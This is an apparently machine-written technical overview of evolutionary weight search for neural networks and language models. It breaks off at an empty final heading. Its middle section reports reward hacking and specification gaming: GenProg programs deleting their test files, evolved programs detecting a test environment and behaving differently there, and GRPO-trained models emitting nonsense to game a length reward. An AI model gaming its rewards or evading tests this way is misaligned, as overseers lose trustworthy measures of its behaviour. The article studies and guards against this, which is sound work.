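# Evolutionary search over neural network weights: methods, results and known failures

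## Networks, populations and fitness scores

Evolutionary search over neural network weights trains a network by making many slightly different copies of it, measuring how well each copy performs a task, and building the next version from the copies that did well. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. The method belongs to neuroevolution, a field that also includes searches over a network's wiring and learning rules. Researchers have used weight searches to balance poles, steer simulated robots and play video games, and since 2025 to adjust large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

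### A network as a list of numbers

A neural network is a function. It takes in a list of numbers x, such as the readings of a robot's sensors, and returns another list y, such as the forces to apply at the robot's joints. Between the two lie several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, adds a further number to each result, and applies some simple nonlinear rule, for example one that turns every negative value into zero. The adjustable numbers are the weights, and they determine what the network computes. (Engineers often call the added numbers biases. A search adjusts them in the same way, so they count as weights too.)

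Even a small network has many weights. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a simulated two-legged walker with 24 sensor inputs and four motors. Suppose its network has two intermediate layers of 40 units each. The first layer then needs 24 × 40 + 40 = 1,000 weights, the second 40 × 40 + 40 = 1,640, and the output layer 40 × 4 + 4 = 164, for a total of 2,804. Listed in a fixed order, these weights form W, and the network maps inputs x to outputs y = F(x, W). Searching over weights means looking for a good W. Large language models have the same form, with billions of entries in W.

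Most networks learn by gradient training. An error function measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains from rewards instead of correct answers, usually also uses backpropagation, but adjusts the weights along an estimated gradient to increase the reward. Backpropagation is very efficient because one backward pass gives the gradient for all the weights. However, it needs a derivative at every step it passes through, and memory to store the intermediate results of the forward calculation.

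### The evolutionary loop

The crudest alternative is to fill W with random numbers, test the network, and repeat until one works. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, adds selection to this method. The algorithm scores the network with each of 100 random sets of weights, keeps the best 20 sets, and discards the other 80. It replaces those 80 with new sets made from the survivors, partly by crossover, which picks each weight at random from one of two parents, and partly by mutation, which changes some weights at random. It then scores all 100 again and repeats the process until a network is good enough.

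The population is the set of candidate networks in one round, and its size is N, here 100. A generation is one round of varying, scoring and selecting. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score. For a game-playing network the score may be the number of games won; for the walker it is mostly the distance covered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differences in fitness. Copying a list of numbers in a computer's memory and changing some of them satisfies the first two conditions.

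Selection uses only one number per network, its fitness score, even if the network has played a game for thousands of moves. A population of 100 therefore yields 100 numbers per generation, whereas a single backward pass yields a slope for every weight. Evolutionary search needs only a score from the task, but it usually has to run the network many more times than gradient-based training does.

### The fitness landscape

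In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed picturing evolution as movement over a landscape. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is a location, and its fitness is the height there. With two weights, the landscape would be an ordinary relief map. The landscape for the walker's network would have 2,804 horizontal dimensions, plus one for height.

The highest point in the landscape is the global peak. A local peak is higher than everything near it but may be far below the global one. *The Basics*, the textbook's second chapter, illustrates this with a walker stuck at a local peak, although the same network can walk successfully with other settings. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) notes that a reward signal may also encourage actions that keep an agent from ever finding the best behaviour. Researchers call such a landscape deceptive. A population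 gives some protection, because its members can occupy several peaks at once and crossover can make long jumps between them. However, *The Basics* warns that in practice most of the survivors in a simple genetic algorithm drift together towards one local peak.

Some regions are flat, so candidates there score the same and selection has no basis for choosing among them. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, encountered a similar problem when they evolved networks to play Atari video games. In some games, randomly altered networks tended to choose one particular action whatever appeared on the screen. These candidates had different weights but behaved almost identically, so their scores gave little information about which changes were useful. The team rescaled the signals inside the network so that small differences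 in the image had more effect on its choices.

A neutral change alters the weights or structure but leaves fitness the same. Salimans and colleagues describe a model that multiplies an input x by a weight w. If the model receives the same input twice, with weights w₁ and w₂, its output is x·w₁ + x·w₂, which depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Raising w₁ by 5 and lowering w₂ by 5 therefore changes the list W but not the output. The landscape has gained a dimension, but fitness is constant along one direction. Salimans and colleagues use the example to argue a different point, that doubling the number of weights need not make the search harder, because the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the result.

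Larger networks have many such directions. If two units in the same layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. Neutral changes can also accumulate over generations, a process called drift, because selection neither favours nor removes them. A drifting population's fitness looks flat on a plot, but its weights are changing and may reach a point from which a further change can raise fitness.

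The relief map can also mislead because it shows only three dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, two peaks that seem to be separated by a valley may be connected by a level or rising path around it. Biologists still disagree about how often real fitness peaks are isolated. When a search stops improving, that does not prove it has reached a peak.

### Selection with and without a target

Software can imitate two kinds of biological selection. Lehman and colleagues compare the first to horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses, and a researcher who wants a walking robot writes a fitness function that measures how far each robot gets before it falls. In both cases, selection reflects a human goal. Engineers usually use this kind of selection, and searches over network weights normally use it too.

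In the second mode, digital natural selection, nobody sets a target or writes a fitness function. The individuals are programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a computer with limited resources. They compete for processor time to copy their code or for storage space to write it. Programs that secure enough of either leave descendants, and the others disappear. An observer can count a program's descendants afterwards and call that number its fitness, but the number is a result of the competition. Lehman and colleagues describe this mode as open-ended. Researchers mostly use these systems as laboratory models of evolution.

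A fitness function steadily pushes a search towards a goal, but its author may have written down the wrong one. Competition for resources among self-copying programs avoids that risk, but it may not produce anything useful to people. Evidence that these programs keep changing is therefore weak evidence that a search with a fixed score will keep improving.

### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

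A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate individuals. The best become parents, and their offspring are mutated copies, sometimes with crossover between two parents. The loop with 100 networks and 20 survivors is an example. The computer scientist John Holland introduced the method in the 1970s.

An evolution strategy, as the term is now commonly used for large networks, keeps one central network. In each generation, the program makes N copies, adds a different set of random changes to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then moves the central network by an average of those changes, in which changes with higher scores count more, and discards the copies. The perturbation scale σ is the size of the random changes, and the update scale α controls how far the central network moves. Older evolution strategies kept the best individuals instead, and *The Basics* still describes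 some of that kind, so the term can refer to either procedure.

Such and colleagues class the score-weighted evolution strategy as a gradient-based method because its average approximates the slope of the fitness landscape, even without computing a derivative. Their genetic algorithm keeps the networks that scored well and randomly changes their weights, without estimating a slope.

### When evolution is a natural choice

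Gradient training usually works better than evolutionary search when correct answers are available and the error is differentiable. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* reports a test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a population of 101 and 300 rounds of training. Backpropagation classified 98.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.1% for the best evolutionary method and 82.4% for a simple genetic algorithm. These results come from single runs, but the task is easy and the ranking is expected.

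The case for evolution is stronger when a score is easy to measure but hard to differentiate, such as a win or a loss. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a recent example, aims to make a language model's statements about its own knowledge agree with its actual answers. Fitness depends on the relation between two separate outputs, the direct answer and the model's statement about that answer, while standard gradient training works through individual examples. An evolution strategy only needs to run the model and score the pair. A missing derivative does not by itself rule out gradient methods, because reinforcement learning can avoid differentiating the reward by choosing actions at random and making the well-rewarded ones more likely.

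Late rewards are a harder problem for policy-gradient methods, the type of reinforcement learning just described. If a robot takes T actions and learns only at the end whether it succeeded, these methods have to spread the credit over all T actions. Salimans and colleagues show that, when single actions correlate only weakly with the reward, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to T. An evolution strategy makes its random choice once, in the weights, before the episode starts, so the corresponding term in its variance does not depend on T. Remedies in reinforcement learning include discounting distant rewards and training a second function to predict future reward, but both can bias the estimate when an action has lasting effects.

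Backpropagation has to store intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of graphics processor memory when a model has billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models using only forward passes. Their program adds random numbers to the model's weights in place, one layer at a time, then regenerates the same numbers after the evaluation and subtracts them. Each evaluation therefore needs temporary storage for only one layer's worth of numbers beyond the model itself.

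### From wing design to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Germany from the 1960s, at first for engineering problems such as the shape of wings, and described the method in works published in 1973 and 1977. *Introduction* dates neuroevolution to the late 1980s and lists several papers from 1989, including ones by Montana and Davis and by Whitley and Hanson. The networks in these papers were small. According to Miikkulainen's encyclopedia entry *Neuroevolution*, the original motive was to train networks for sequences of decisions in which no one knows the right action and feedback is rare.

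Work on deep networks followed in 2017. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI ran an evolution strategy on up to 1,440 parallel workers and trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. Later that year, Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm with a population of 1,000 to evolve Atari-playing networks with more than four million weights.

For several years the networks grew little beyond that size, and many researchers assumed that direct search over billions of weights was hopeless. In September 2025 Qiu and colleagues applied an evolution strategy to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights. They used a population of 30, whereas earlier evolution strategies had needed 10,000 or more for networks a thousand times smaller.

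## Writing the fitness function

A fitness function has to give different scores to better and worse candidates, and a high score has to mean that the candidate does what the designer wanted.

### From a goal to a number

In the 1990s Peter Bentley wanted a computer to evolve a table, and professional designers doubted that anyone could write a meaningful score for one. According to Lehman and colleagues, Bentley separately scored whether the upper surface was flat, whether the object stayed upright with a weight on top, and whether it was light enough to carry. The search produced several working designs, one of which was built and used for nearly two decades.

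For a language model, the goal might be to solve maths problems. The program gives each candidate a batch of questions and uses the share of correct answers as the score. With 16 questions, only 17 scores are possible. A finer score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answers. Almost any change to the weights alters this average, but calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities. The average can also rise without the model answering more questions correctly.

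### When candidates tie

Most evolution strategies normalise the scores in each generation by subtracting their mean. If every candidate answers 7 of the 16 questions correctly, every normalised score is zero and the central network's weights do not change.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how often such ties occur. Their evolution strategy tests candidates in pairs. For each set of random changes ε, it scores the networks W + σε and W − σε on the same B questions, and the difference between the two scores is the pair's advantage. If the advantage is zero, the pair gives no information about which way to move. The probability of this is the zero-advantage probability q:

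q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · p₀(1 − p₀)(1 − ρ))

Here p₀ is the base accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right before training. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two copies agree on which questions they get right.

The formula above comes from counting disagreements. A question contributes +1 if only the first copy answers it correctly, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. This contribution has mean zero and variance 2p₀(1 − p₀)(1 − ρ). Over B questions, the total roughly follows a bell curve with variance V = 2Bp₀(1 − p₀)(1 − ρ). The probability of a tie is approximately the height of this curve at zero, 1/√(2πV).

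Cho and Han checked the formula on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The base accuracy was 0.466 and the correlation 0.424. For a batch of 16, the formula gives 1/√(4π × 16 × 0.249 × 0.576), or about 0.19, and 19% of the 200 pairs they tested tied. With a batch of four, 40% tied. Quadrupling the batch size B roughly halves q, because q is proportional to 1/√B.

Accuracy affects q through p₀(1 − p₀), which is largest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the same model answered only 5% of the questions correctly, with the same batch of 16 and the same correlation, the formula would give a q of about 0.43. Correlation also affects how often pairs tie. On batches of four, the seven-billion-weight version of the model, at 64% accuracy, tied in half of its pairs. The half-billion-weight version, at 31% accuracy, tied in only 35% because its two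 copies disagreed more.

If each pair ties with probability q, all n pairs in a generation tie with probability qⁿ. With two pairs (four networks), this happens in about 4% of generations at q = 0.19 and about 18% at q = 0.43. Keeping the risk below 5% takes two pairs at q = 0.19 and four at q = 0.43. Cho and Han never needed more than five pairs in the 12 combinations of model and batch size they measured. Having enough pairs only makes it likely that at least one carries information. Their runs with two pairs still collapsed until they switched off score normalisation, which is part of computing the update.

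The formula assumes that all the questions are about equally hard. If half are trivial for the model and half are far too hard, its average accuracy is 50%, but small changes to the weights rarely change an answer, so q approaches 1. Counting ties directly before training is therefore safer. Cho and Han recommend drawing 200 random changes at the intended σ, scoring both copies on one fixed batch and counting the ties. With 16 questions, this takes 6,400 forward passes, about as many as a few training rounds. If too many pairs tie, a larger batch or questions of intermediate difficulty will help without changing what the score measures. A finer score will also help, but it may reward something other than accuracy.

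### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers sent them. They think the most common surprise in digital evolution is a misspecified fitness function, which gives high scores to candidates that do not do what its author intended. A loophole is often easier to reach than the intended behaviour.

Peter Krčah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and first rewarded the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krčah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Scores on the new measure rose almost tenfold for some very tall creatures. Watching them revealed that each was a long pole with a heavy head, and that it kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

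Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They rewarded eating food, punished eating poison, and changed which objects were edible each generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. This led the researchers to discover that food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its most recent reward. They fixed this by randomising the order.

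Evolution can also interfere with the scoring. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by how closely their output matched ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and without them the scoring code gave every program a perfect score.

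Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so their collection is not evidence of how often this happens. The cases they collected involve very different kinds of score, including some that experienced researchers had already corrected once.

### Do evolution strategies game rewards less?

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, usually called reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to it, based on an experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers.

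The reward was −|answer length − reference length|, in characters, where the reference was the shortest correct answer. Training used only two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other whether penguins can fly if all birds can. Eight other prompts were used for testing, including one asking for the capital of France. The reward did not check whether an answer was correct, so "Tokyo" or any other five characters would score as well as "Paris".

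The comparison method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO used groups of 30 and the evolution strategy used a population of 30. Both ran for 1,000 rounds with four random seeds. Qiu and colleagues also measured KL divergence, or how far the trained model's output probabilities had moved from the original model's. Some GRPO runs included a penalty on this divergence, with weight β, but the evolution strategy had none.

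| Method | Mean reward | KL divergence | Gaming observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

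The rewards are rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a difference of 2,000 characters. The averages leave out models that gamed the reward. With little or no penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Qiu and colleagues saw no such behaviour from the evolution strategy, although a forum post about the work, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, mentions "a couple of examples". Models trained with GRPO gamed the reward more often, and a suitable penalty prevented this.

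This test covered only one model and one scoring flaw. The flaw was also mild, because a short correct answer scored as high as nonsense of the same length. An evolution strategy could therefore reach the top score with short correct answers, which is not possible when exploiting a flaw scores higher than answering correctly.

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that GRPO optimises a single network, while an evolution strategy optimises the average fitness of a distribution of networks, W + σε, over all the random changes ε. They argue that when a network exploits flaws in the reward, networks with similar weights usually have low fitness, so the average around it is low.

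The idea comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They used an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a policy-gradient method to train networks of about 167,000 weights to control a walking humanoid. From each method, they chose networks that scored about 6,000. When they changed the weights at random, the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others. This is good evidence that evolution strategies find networks that tolerate changes to their weights, at least when σ is large enough, but the experiment did not test gaming.

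The explanation works only if networks that game a reward are more isolated than networks that behave as intended, and the opposite can be true. In another of the anecdotes, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connection weights of small robots that had to drive towards a light. They expected smooth steering, but many robots spun their way there. Spinning was a legitimate solution, but it worked across a very large range of weights, while smooth steering needed finely balanced ones. If an exploit works across a larger range of weights than the intended behaviour, averaging over neighbouring networks will favour the exploit.

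Most of the anecdotes involve genetic algorithms or related methods, which do not optimise the average in this way, so they are only indirect evidence against Qiu and colleagues. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) provides a more direct counterexample, using an evolution strategy to train a 1.7-million-weight network to play Atari games. In Q\*bert, one run found an unknown bug. After completing the first level, the player jumped around apparently at random, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in their starting conditions, but still averaged 263,242, compared with 16,673 for the next best of the three runs.

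An exploit that usually fails can therefore be selected if it scores high enough when it works. Unlike Qiu and colleagues' update, the one in that experiment averaged only the best 50 of 798 candidates. This may have helped the exploit, because a behaviour that worked for about 6% of candidates could determine the whole step.

Qiu and colleagues offer a second reason, which may explain their result better. GRPO explores by sampling each token, a word or piece of a word, at random, so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol that earns a high reward. Their evolution strategy changes the weights and then always takes the most probable token. No experiment has yet separated the two explanations. A test could add random changes at the evolution strategy's σ to the weights of a GRPO model that games the reward, and see whether its score falls.

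*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking that arises from changing weights, selecting among outputs and changing prompts. In a small worked example, the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring flaw lies. The conciseness result is likewise best read as evidence about one flaw, so anyone running an evolution strategy still needs to check for reward hacking.

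### Checking the winners

A held-out test scores the final network on tasks not used in selection. Such a test would have caught the networks that relied on food and poison alternating, if it had used a different order. Repeating the evaluation from different starting points, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did, reveals exploits that work only sometimes.

A test should be kept out of the selection process, because selecting on its results can favor programs that evade it. Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster by testing each mutant in a separate environment and deleting any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

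Someone has to read the answers, or watch the highest-scoring networks act in a robot or game task, because testing on new tasks will not reveal a fault in the scoring rule. In the conciseness experiment, nonsense of the right length would get full marks on any number of new prompts. Sudden jumps in fitness and surprisingly easy successes deserve attention first. When Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed and recorded a force of zero.

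Inspecting behaviour matters more for weights than for written instructions, because nobody can find an exploit by reading a list of weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) searched for better prompts under flawed rewards and found that the winning prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains.

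The remaining check is to rescore the winners with a second measure closer to the real goal. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a pair of rewards is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the first and lowers the second. For short answers, the second measure could be the share that are correct. KL divergence from the original model is a poor substitute, since the GRPO models with the highest average divergence showed no gaming.

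It helps to rescore networks saved throughout the run with the second measure, as well as the last one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a proxy reward and the true one grows as optimisation gets stronger, so an earlier network may be better than the final one. If the second measure is then added to the fitness function, the search can exploit it too, as Krčah's creatures did, and the next check will need a new measure.

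## Choosing how networks vary and which survive

An evolutionary search with a usable fitness function still needs rules for producing new candidates from old ones and for choosing which survive. A plain evolution strategy keeps only its central network from one generation to the next. Other methods keep many individuals, combine parents, grow the network's structure or learn which changes to try. These alternatives all need extra computation or suit only certain tasks.

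### Mutation without crossover

Such and colleagues deliberately chose a very simple genetic algorithm for their 2017 experiments. On Atari games, the program ranked the population by score in each generation and kept the best 20 networks as parents, a procedure called truncation selection. It then made 1,000 offspring, each time picking one of the 20 parents at random and changing all its weights:

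W′ = W + σε

The random changes ε were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ was 0.002. Every parent had the same chance of reproducing, whatever its score. One more place in the next generation went to the elite, an unchanged copy of the best network. Without it, a run can lose its best network to unlucky mutations.

Atari scores vary with the starting conditions, so the top-ranked network may have been lucky. The program therefore tested the top ten networks for 30 more episodes each and made the one with the highest average the elite. These 300 episodes added about 30% to the number of episodes in a generation.

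A thousand networks with four million weights each would fill about 16 gigabytes. Such and colleagues instead stored each network as a list of seeds, the starting values for a random-number generator. The generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so one seed for the initial weights and one for each later mutation are enough to rebuild a network exactly. With 28-bit seeds, a network that is 500 generations old takes up about 1,750 bytes instead of 16 megabytes. The final Atari networks shrank by a factor of 8,000 to 50,000, so sending them between machines took little bandwidth. However, rebuilding a network takes time, and the method cannot compress a network trained with gradients.

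With one billion game frames per run, the genetic algorithm beat an evolution strategy on six of 13 games. It scored 4,536 against 370 on Frostbite, but 76,273 against 1,267,410 on Atlantis. The best of many random networks also beat the evolution strategy on three games, which suggests that some of the games were poor tests of either method. The genetic algorithm outscored random search on all 13 games, significantly on nine. On the walking humanoid, it took about 1,500 generations to reach a score of 6,000, while the evolution strategy took about 100.

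A genetic algorithm has an advantage when a few candidates succeed but their neighbours fail, because it can keep the few that succeed. In a maze experiment, the evolution strategy stalled near a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs. Such and colleagues think this happened because the strategy follows the average score of its candidates, most of which may have hit the walls. The genetic algorithm got past the corridor but became stuck in a later trap.

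### Why crossover often fails

In neural networks, crossover often destroys the strengths of two parents instead of combining them as intended. This happens because hidden units, the ones in the intermediate layers, can swap places without affecting the output. Ten hidden units in one layer have 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, so two good parents may have the same unit in different positions.

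Take a network that should return |x|, the absolute value of its input. It has two hidden units. Each multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1, one unit handles positive inputs, the other handles negative inputs, and the sum is |x|. With each unit's incoming weight listed before its outgoing weight, two equally good parents are:

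- P = (1, 1, −1, 1)
- Q = (−1, 1, 1, 1)

A child with its first unit from P and its second from Q has the weights (1, 1, 1, 1). It has two copies of the unit for positive inputs and none of the unit for negative inputs, so it returns 6 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −3. Averaging the parents gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which returns 0 for every input. If crossover picks each weight at random from either parent, half of the possible children compute a different function from their parents, even though P and Q compute the same one.

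*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) measured the damage in larger networks. Uriot and Izzo trained 400 networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, to classify small photographs into ten categories. The networks started from different random weights. They were then paired, and each pair's weights were averaged to produce a child. Parents with about 40% accuracy produced children with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

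Aligning the parent networks before averaging their weights raised the averaged network's accuracy to 25%, still well below that of the parents. The program ran both parents on the same images, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and matched units whose responses correlated. It then reordered the units so that matching ones were in the same position. Reordering cannot help when a unit in one network has no counterpart in the other.

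Larger and newer designs have the same problem. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that reordering the channels of image networks can also leave the output unchanged, as can reordering the attention heads of transformers, the networks behind most language models. Crossover is safer between parents that share a recent ancestor, because their units are usually still in the same positions. Crossover has therefore returned in work on language models, where many specialised models descend from one base model.

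### NEAT and the history of each connection

Another solution is to record where each part of a network came from. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a genetic algorithm that changes both the wiring and the weights. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Mutations can then add a connection or insert a unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, the program disables the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the unit has weight 1 and the connection out of it has the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

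NEAT gives each new connection a number from a global counter, and the connection's descendants inherit that number. If the same structural mutation occurs twice in one generation, both copies receive the same number. During crossover, NEAT uses these historical markings to line up the parents' connections. It picks each matching connection at random from one of the parents and takes unmatched connections from the fitter parent. It can therefore cross networks of different sizes without analysing what their units do. However, matching connections may serve different functions, because two lineages can inherit the same unit and adapt it differently.

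New structure also needs time. It usually lowers fitness until its weights have adapted, so ordinary selection would remove it first. NEAT protects it by dividing the population into species according to a distance:

δ = c₁E/G + c₂D/G + c₃w̄

E and D count the connections that only one of the two networks has. E counts those numbered higher than any connection in the other network, and D counts the rest. w̄ is the average difference between the weights of connections that both networks have, G is the number of genes in the larger network's description, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each term. Networks whose distance is below a threshold belong to the same species.

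The algorithm then divides each network's fitness by the number of members in its species. Each species receives offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' adjusted scores, which equals the species' average fitness. If two species average 10 and 8, they split 150 offspring about 83 to 67, whatever their current sizes. A small species with a promising new structure can therefore survive while its average fitness is still slightly lower than that of other species.

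Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a cart that has to balance two poles at once. When the network could not see velocities, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average, compared with 169,466 for the best method with a fixed structure. They then removed parts of NEAT on the easier version of the task, with velocities:

| Version | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
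| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random initial structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random initial structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, ten hidden units from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs. Crossover helped, but starting with small networks and growing them helped far more. NEAT's solutions on this task had at most four hidden units, so the results support using it for small controllers whose best structure is unknown, but don't show that it would work for networks with millions of weights. Networks may also accumulate useless structure as they grow.

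### CMA-ES and the shape of the search

A plain evolution strategy changes every weight independently and by the same typical amount, σ, so its candidates form a round cloud around the central network. This is inefficient when good networks lie along a narrow ridge, as when a robot stays upright only if two weights rise together, because most candidates miss the ridge unless σ is very small.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns how to stretch the cloud of candidates. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) writes each candidate as m + σz, where m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the step size, and z comes from a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix C. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each weight's changes, and the other entries record which weights tend to change together. After scoring the candidates, the program moves m to a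 weighted average of the best ones, with higher ranks counting more. It also adjusts σ and C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. On the ridge, the entry linking the two weights grows, so the program can take longer steps in the useful direction.

For d weights, C is a symmetric d-by-d matrix, so it has (d² + d)/2 free numbers, as *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) notes. Two weights need three numbers, and the walker with 2,804 weights needs about 3.9 million. An Atari network with four million weights would need eight trillion, or about 32 terabytes at four bytes each. The search also has to learn these numbers from scored candidates. If this takes around d² candidates, the method becomes impractical even when the matrix fits in memory. A smaller version keeps only the d diagonal entries, but it can't represent two weights that need to change together.

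CMA-ES can still tune a large model if it searches only a few numbers. In *ESSA*, Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) applied it to adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a language model. Their adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix. They first trained the adapters with gradients on example answers. They then split A and B into directions and strengths (singular values), kept the directions fixed, and used CMA-ES to adjust the strengths. For Qwen2.5-7B, this left about 1,800 numbers to search: eight strengths for each of two matrices, at four places in each of 28 layers.

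On the GSM8K maths problems, this method raised accuracy from 72.3% to 86.7%. GRPO scored 82.3% when training only the adapters and 87.0% when training all the weights. The small search space limited performance more on an instruction-following test with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, where CMA-ES scored 55.5%, compared with 48.3% for GRPO on adapters and 69.2% for GRPO on all weights. Korotyshova and colleagues also applied their method to a 72-billion-weight model, which fitted on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor after they stored its weights at lower precision.

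This success probably came more from reducing the number of searched values than from learning how they interact. In the same small search space, a plain evolution strategy with a round cloud, which ignores those interactions, finished with higher accuracy on GSM8K. Korotyshova and colleagues kept CMA-ES because it improved faster early on and needed no separate tuning of its step size. On harder maths problems, CMA-ES reached 73.2% validation accuracy after about 2,000 candidate evaluations. That is probably far too few to learn the full matrix, which has about 3.2 million entries when 1,800 numbers are searched.

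### Searching for a way to merge models

Model merging combines the weights of existing models and can reduce a search over billions of weights to a search over a few mixing coefficients. If several models were trained further from the same base model, subtracting the base weights from each model's weights gives the changes made by that training. The merged model is the base weights plus the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its coefficient. People often choose the coefficients by intuition.

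Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used CMA-ES to choose how to merge models. To get a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, they merged one Japanese model and two English maths models, all descended from Mistral-7B. The search set two numbers for each source model: how strongly to apply its changes from Mistral-7B and what share of those changes to keep. This made six numbers in total, for which the standard population size was nine. Fitness was accuracy on 1,069 translated problems, and the search tried 1,000 candidates, so it required about a million answers.

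A correct solution needed both the right number and reasoning written in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues tested the results on 250 separate problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6% |
| English maths source models | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| Same merging method with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best gradient fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |
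| Evolved merge with further layers from the Japanese model | 55.2% |

The search clearly improved on the standard settings. The last two rows differ by only eight problems, so the benefit of adding layers is less certain.

The merged model solved some problems that all three source models had failed, but it did not necessarily learn new mathematics. The maths models may have failed because they could not explain their reasoning in Japanese. Korotyshova and colleagues point out that merging searches for coefficients to combine existing models and does not learn new behaviour.

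Evolution may also use more evaluations than necessary to find six numbers. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that evaluating so many candidates takes substantial resources. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to predict which candidate is worth testing next. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method gives competitive results with far fewer evaluations, particularly when the search only sets continuous mixing weights. The case for evolution is stronger when the search also rearranges layers.

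### Populations of language models

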